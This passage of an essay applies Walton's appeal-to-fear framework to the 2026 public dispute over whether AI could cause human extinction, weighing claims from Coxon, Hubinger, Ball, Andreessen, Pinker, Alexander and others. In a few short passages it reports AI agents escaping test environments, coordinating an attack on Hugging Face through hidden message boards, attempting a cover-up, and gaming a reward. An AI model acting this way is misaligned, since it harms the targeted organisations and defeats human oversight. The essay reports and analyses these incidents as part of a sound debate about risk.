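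Walton's question about how likely the act is to lead to the harm is much harder to answer. Coxon's main evidence for the danger was that "the people building AI earnestly believe" in it. This was largely accurate as a report of what they believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a post in which Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), reports that Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But their agreement is still expert belief. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate,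 and other serious researchers put the risk far lower or near zero.

There was some physical evidence. Models from several developers had broken out of secure test environments and into real companies without being asked to, and Coxon cited one such attack, on the AI company Hugging Face. These incidents show that models sometimes do harmful things their makers did not intend and could not prevent. Extinction would require further steps, such as models becoming far more capable while people still cannot control them, and the thread offers only forecasts about those steps.

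When Coxon charges that neither company "is acting responsibly", he is judging their decision to take the risk at all. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later.

Coxon relies most on emotion when appealing to colleagues. Coxon asked them to consider "what the next few years will actually feel like", and wrote that nobody should launch such a gamble "from a private company's Slack". The second remark appeals more to indignation than to fear, and it rests on the claim that a few employees are risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. The indignation is fitting if the risk is real, but it doesn't help show that the risk is real.

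Coxon himself mentioned another way to avoid the harm, which is for American laboratories to agree to slow down. He thought warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made such agreements more achievable. Amodei also proposed an alternative in an essay on pacing AI development, published the day before his CNN interview, but he said that pacing did not mean halting. The thread describes a ban as "costly" but doesn't say what the costs are, who would enforce it, or what other countries would do. In the interview, Coxon said that fear of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead, which partly addresses the question about other countries.

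By Walton's standard, this appeal is weak in places because it leaves critical questions open, but it is not fallacious. Coxon did not block those questions, and he later addressed some of them. His motives also matter, because he asked readers to trust his account of fears that executives "express privately". He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which counts in his favour. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he had accused that company as well. paddo reports that sceptics also noticed a *Wall Street Journal* exclusive published 18 minutes before the thread appeared. The timing suggests planning, which is normal for someone with a message and is weak evidence of whether he meant it.

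### Who counts as an expert?

Much of Coxon's case rests on what AI researchers believe, so it matters whether their belief deserves trust. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay, Philip Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked whether it does. He wrote that they assumed the people who make the technology must know best. He cited the linguist Emily Bender, who objected to "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. Ball thinks the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and now seems to believe it.

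This objection is better than the charge of cynicism because it allows that experts can be sincere and still be wrong. Forecasting extinction requires knowing both how to train a model and how governments, armies and markets would respond to one, and an expert in the first may not understand the second.

Alexander replies that the worry extends well beyond the companies. He cites a 2024 survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Alexander also notes that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, have campaigned on the danger since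 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, is not worried.

The survey is strong evidence that the fear is not just a story told by companies. Ball's own examples also suggest this, since he traces the warnings to Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, neither of whom was selling AI. Alexander goes further and says that independent experts are "just as concerned" as those in companies, but the figures he quotes do not compare the two groups, and Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to speak out.

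The survey also doesn't answer Ball's question about expertise. Academics who write machine learning papers have much the same training as the people at Anthropic, and often the same friends and reading, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if 1,580 people had reached the conclusion independently. People with strong views about AI risk may also have been more willing to take part. Answers to such questions are also unstable. Nolan notes that in a similar survey in 2022, the typical researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, but 10% when the question specified that humans had lost control of it. The second outcome is included in the first and can't be more likely, so the wording must have affected the answers.

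Such numbers cannot support a precise estimate, and experts have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Newport recalls in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that in 2023 a former OpenAI engineer was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. But according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened this estimate to 4.7 months in February, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend too.

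To show that Hubinger exaggerates, a critic has to say how much lower the figure should be and give a reason, and "it sounds like science fiction" is not a reason. Even if Hubinger's 10% were ten times too high, the chance of everyone dying within a decade would still be 1%, which was enough to send an engineer to the dam.

### Does the fear do harm?

Natasha Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whether or not tech executives believe their warnings, talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms that AI already causes. She adds that it came just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of such distraction in ordinary readers, though legislators and editors may differ. Lennard's own examples also suggest, if only weakly, that the Warnings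 did not distract the public, since that opposition grew during years of loud warnings about extinction. She also mentions that AI shares had fallen during the latest round of warnings, which is some evidence against the view that the warnings were meant to raise share prices.

Ng and Sacks worry about smaller firms. Safety rules can cost a start-up more, relative to its size, than they cost Anthropic, and they can discourage companies from releasing models that others may freely download and modify. Whether a law has these effects depends on its contents. SB-1047, the California bill that Ng mentions, was aimed at models that cost over $100 million to train, which no small start-up could have afforded. Its opponents replied that small firms build on large companies' free models and would suffer if those disappeared. That is a serious argument about the bill, whatever its supporters' motives.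 Ng says in his letter that he usually prefers to argue about what a policy would do, because motives are hard to guess.

Warnings can also leave people frightened with nothing to do about it. A journalist at Fortune (2026) described Coxon's thread as another post that left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Newport says that such messages damage the mental health of tens of millions of people, though he offers no measurement. Coxon's thread did give almost all of its readers nothing to do, which is a weakness. Its first post had 169 million views within five days, according to paddo, but he directed his closing appeal to AI researchers, who could act on it. Witte's model predicts that people who are frightened and see no way to act will control their fear instead of the danger.

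The most serious charge is that warnings lead to violence. In April 2026 police arrested a man after a petrol bomb attack on Altman's home in San Francisco. He had written online about existential risk from AI, and according to the newsletter essay *On AI Doom*, he was carrying documents that said AI companies were driving humanity towards near-certain extinction. The essay argues that this is close to what leading figures say, and quotes Amodei's 25% chance of a "really, really bad outcome" and Musk's 20% chance of extinction. A 25% chance is far from near-certainty, though some prominent campaigners are close to certain.

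If the attacker acted on these beliefs, the warnings probably contributed, though it is hard to tell how much from one case. Fear of AI also does not explain everything that followed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that people in the AI world quickly condemned the attack, while many outsiders cheered it online, much as others had cheered earlier violence against corporate targets. Two more people were arrested within 48 hours for shooting at the house, and they reportedly had no connection with the first suspect.

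The risk of violence is a reason for speakers to avoid claiming certainty they do not have, to condemn attacks, and to point frightened people towards lawful action that might work. It is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. If a resident attacked the dam's owner, the town would have to protect the owner, but it would still need the engineer to assess whether the dam was safe.

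## Do people who dismiss the danger appeal to emotion too?

People who think the warnings about AI are overblown often present themselves as the calm side of the argument, but calm is also a feeling, and people can be calm for bad reasons. Clark (2025) made this charge in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the speech that drew Sacks's accusation of fearmongering. As a child, Clark saw shapes in his dark bedroom and took them for creatures, until he turned on the light and found a pile of clothes or a lampshade. He said that with AI, people have turned on the light and found real creatures, yet many "desperately want to believe" they are looking at clothes on a chair.

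The story isn't evidence about AI, but Clark also offered some evidence. In 2016, he and Amodei published a video of an AI system that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. The system never finished the race because it could score more by circling back to the same target, hitting walls and catching fire as it went. Clark thinks today's models have the same fault, since developers still train them to maximize a score that only roughly matches what people want. He added that AI was already writing some of the code for its successors.

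This is a reason to worry about control. It does not support his claim that anyone who thinks the creature isn't real is "guaranteed to lose", because if AI proves easy to control, people who treated it as an ordinary tool will have lost nothing. It also does not show that sceptics hold their beliefs because they want to. That is a guess about motives, like the guess that people who warn about AI do so for money.

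Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, had earlier applied the same rule to fear and calm in *Twelve Virtues of Rationality* (2006). When an iron approaches someone's face, rationality opposes their fear if they mistakenly think the iron is hot, and their calm if they mistakenly think it is cool. The rule extends the idea of a fitting emotion to calm, so a listener can ask the same questions about a soothing speech as about a frightening one.

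### Ridicule and labels

Six days after Coxon resigned, President Trump declared himself "the Hoax Buster". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes his account of the hoax, which included the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". Coxon had warned about companies racing to build AI that improves itself. Marching robots are easier to ridicule, but ridiculing them does not answer Coxon's warning. The word "hoax" also implies deliberate deception, so Trump would need evidence that people such as Hinton do not believe what they say.

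Calling someone a "doomer" takes less effort than caricaturing them. The label groups people by their conclusion and makes it easier to ignore their reasons. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted those from dozens of hostile accounts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, is a "doomer cult". All nine spiked after Coxon's resignation. Many of the accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, though some had none that Johnston could find.

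Johnston picked accounts because they were spreading these attacks, so the data cannot be used to estimate how common they are among sceptics generally. One of the nine lines, that existing liability laws make new regulation unnecessary, is also an argument and deserves an answer regardless of who pays for it.

People who warn about AI risk use labels too. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, calls people who doubt a forecast "deniers", a word more often used for people who reject established facts. The article's subtitle includes the words "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively". Futrelle also compares incidents of AI misbehaviour to cockroaches, partly to disgust readers, but also to argue that one sighting usually means an infestation, and supports this with a list of the incidents that followed the first. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*,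 chose a less helpful comparison. Covid killed millions of people, so it might serve as a warning against overreacting to AI, but it is a poor example of an imaginary danger.

### Hope

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology". His examples include vaccines for pandemics and electric light for darkness. These show that technology has solved many problems, but not that it will solve all of them, or solve them in time. His claim about every material problem therefore relies partly on hope.

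*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a more careful case for calm. It describes AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". Almost everyone hopes people will stay in control, but the claim that they can is factual and needs its own support. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions take up new technology slowly, however fast its abilities grow, which leaves time to adapt. This is the right kind of support, but whether it is strong enough depends partly on whether AI can do serious damage before institutions have chosen to rely on it.

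### Dying patients and the race with China

Andreessen also appeals to pity and guilt in his manifesto. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Without the word "murder", this is an argument from negative consequences, namely that if governments delay AI, cures will arrive later and people will die waiting. The argument is reasonable if AI would bring those cures sooner. The pity is also fitting, because the patients are real even though nobody can name them yet.

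The strength of the argument depends on the numbers. Suppose a year's delay would lead to 5 million deaths, and developers would spend the year making AI safer. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 1,600 (5 million divided by 8 billion). Someone who thinks the danger is close to zero, or that a year of safety work would achieve nothing, should oppose the delay, while someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of over 10% might well support it. Walton's question about alternatives also matters, because a pause could exempt specialised systems for designing drugs. Calling the delay murder obscures this calculation, and nobody uses that word for clinical trials, which also delay medicines.

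People who want AI developed quickly also appeal to fear. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that "China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not. This argument also has Walton's form, and a listener can ask whether slowing down would give China the lead, how bad that would be, and whether the two countries could slow down together.

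The argument that America must build superintelligence before China does also assumes that the winner could control it. If nobody can, an American system would be as deadly as a Chinese one, and building it first would not help. The argument therefore should not persuade someone who thinks control is impossible. It is much stronger for someone who thinks control is difficult but achievable, because a country with a secure lead could use some of that lead to work on safety, while a country that is behind may feel it has no time.

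### Spite

Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, promises to expose "the billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Readers who dislike billionaires may want to reject the warnings about AI for that reason alone. But Andreessen, who dismisses the warnings, is also a billionaire, so anyone who rejected whatever billionaires say about AI would have to reject his view too.

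Others in the dispute make the same move. Clark told his audience that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade them that AI is just a tool. According to Johnston, the White House shared a post from a Pentagon account saying that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". The slogan encourages patriots to reject an idea because of who holds it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI hype, resisted this temptation in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction and ridicules such forecasts as "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", but he defended Coxon against false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and an unsupported story that Coxon was a Democratic operative. Marcus also separated what Coxon was in a position to know, such as what his colleagues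 believed, from what he was speculating about, which helps readers assess Coxon's claims whatever they feel about him.

### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

The quarrel between Alexander and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker in the autumn of 2026 mixed arguments with emotional appeals. It went back to Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). *A detailed critique of one section* quotes a passage in which Pinker complained that few writers on technological risk consider the psychological effects of "the drumbeat of doom". He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked so grim that they had to focus on themselves and those they loved.

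Pinker argued that warnings may backfire by making people give up. That is a real argument, and Witte's model gives it some support in cases where people see nothing they can do. But the survey did not test warnings, and its respondents may have been gloomy for other reasons. The critique also objected that some writers on these risks had thought hard about such effects and tried to give readers grounds for hope. If Pinker is right, people should warn differently or less often, but that does not show that the danger is small.

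Pinker had separate reasons for thinking the danger small. In a 2023 comment reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that people who fear AI build long chains of reasoning by adding "one dubious assumption after another". This is a good objection to any single scenario. If a forecast needs six steps and each has an 80% chance of being right, the whole chain has a chance of only about 26%. But a 26% chance of catastrophe would still be alarming, and a catastrophe could happen by more than one route. Pinker also joked that parts of the effective altruism movement had "jumped the shark" when they moved on from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with simulated minds. This is ridicule, because the danger of AI does not depend on what else the people who worry about it believe.

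On 20 September 2026 Alexander posted on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous", and challenged him to a public debate. He also accused Pinker of making or sharing claims that people fear AI because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that others should laugh them out of the room. If Pinker did so, the complaint was fair, because none of those claims bears on whether AI is dangerous, though being ridiculed isn't evidence that people who fear AI are right.

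Pinker (2026) replied six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He declined the debate because such events "select for zingers and gotchas", apologised for any offence, and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity. He stood by his view that most of the scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips, and added that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person". That distinction is sound and covers "preposterous", though it would not cover remarks about anyone's sex or lifestyle. Calling an idea preposterous is not an argument by itself, but Pinker also gave reasons. He argued that intelligence is not a single quantity of power that can grow without limit, that any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that a system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

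In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October that his case needed no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He also reviewed statements Pinker made in 2019, 2022 and 2023, which he read as predictions that AI would stall. In 2022, for example, Marcus had pointed out that language models failed at sums like adding one trophy to two. Pinker guessed that larger models would still make such mistakes, but GPT-4 later did the sum easily.

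These failed predictions are a good reason not to rely on Pinker's judgment about what AI will be unable to do. They are much weaker evidence that he is wrong about extinction, because he could be wrong about how clever AI will become and right that it won't kill everyone. Alexander's letter also contained a good deal besides argument. He called Pinker's writing on AI "dishonorable", joked that he had proposed a debate only because California bans duels, and admitted that he would enjoy watching Pinker "squirm".

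Pinker (2026) responded on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* The essay opens with the ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. It sets this ending beside a comic song about nuclear war. Pinker pointed out that 2027 was about six weeks away. Forecasters should be accountable for their dates, but in the passage he quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030.

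*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice, discusses two of Pinker's points. Pinker dismissed Alexander's odds of extinction as "moods with decimal points". The jibe contains a serious objection, that no body of data supports such numbers, but the objection applies equally to a confident estimate near zero. Pinker also argued that people have power over AI because they supply the chips and electricity it depends on, while Alexander expects people to give up that power willingly. Evidence could bear on this second disagreement. Robbins observes that both men think AI is dangerous and want it regulated, yet the public sees only "a frightened man and a calm man".

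### Failed alarms

Optimists can also reply that their calm is based on experience. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, lists eminent people who wrongly predicted catastrophe. After the First World War, a British prime minister said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. H. G. Wells thought the end of "everything we call life" was close. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was heading for a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports a cruder version of this argument from Trump, who attributed the AI warnings to "the same people" who had said everyone would be dead.

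This record gives good reason to discount a warning that rests on the speaker's eminence or confidence. It is a weaker guide to whether extinction can happen, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of it. Some of the examples are also mixed. The next war did come, and it killed tens of millions of people, though hardly through the poison gas many had feared. Mueller himself agrees that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to", and people are unlikely to decide that unless someone persuades them of the danger.

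*Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) argues that past mistakes cannot justify dismissing every new worry. In the dam example, if the last ten residents who called it unsafe were wrong, the council can reasonably expect the eleventh to be wrong too, until she produces a photograph of water coming through the wall. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, suggested that people turn to such analogies to soothe themselves because a 10% chance of doom frightens them. That may be true of some people, but their motive doesn't make the analogies any weaker.

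Mueller adds that people who warn about AI have protected themselves from being proved wrong better than Morgenthau did. If they put the risk at 10% and humanity is still here in ten years, they can claim to have been "90 percent right". He is correct that survival would barely test the forecast, because someone who put the risk at 10% would have given survival a 90% chance, and someone who put it at 1% would have given it a 99% chance. For the same reason, the safe years so far are only weak evidence that people who dismiss the danger are right.

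Failed alarms about AI itself are more informative. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of it. That was a reason to be calmer about GPT-2 and similar models, but not about models that can do things GPT-2 could not. According to Futrelle, about 1,200 AI agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face in 2026 and used secret message boards they had built to plan it and the attempted cover-up.

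In his Idle Words talk *Superintelligence* (2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, who is sceptical of AI catastrophe, describes a case in which calm was clearly justified. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists at Los Alamos took the question seriously, did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well.

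Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for superintelligence, but doubts about a particular scenario can still justify calm about it. For example, an AI that needs people to run the power stations could not exterminate them and keep working. That is a good reason not to fear this scenario while AI depends on people, but it would no longer apply if machines ran the power stations.

### Too calm to be believed

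Some listeners have the opposite complaint, that the warnings show too little emotion. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, accepts that safety researchers are sincere and asks why they struggle to convince people of it. He thinks Hubinger announced a more than 10% chance of extinction as if it were "a fun little factoid". Another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, wrote a long, carefully qualified post giving a chance of perhaps 20% that AI would end normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. Wennerberg says that if he believed this, he would be out of his mind. He finds the protesters who chained themselves to OpenAI's gates easier to believe.

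Deigh's point about flat descriptions gives him some support, but people who work with danger often learn to speak about it calmly. A surgeon can tell a patient in a steady voice that an operation carries a 10% risk of death, and mean it. Tone is weak evidence of what speakers believe and even weaker evidence of whether they are right. A listener who calls frightened speakers hysterical and calm ones insincere would reject a true warning however it was delivered.
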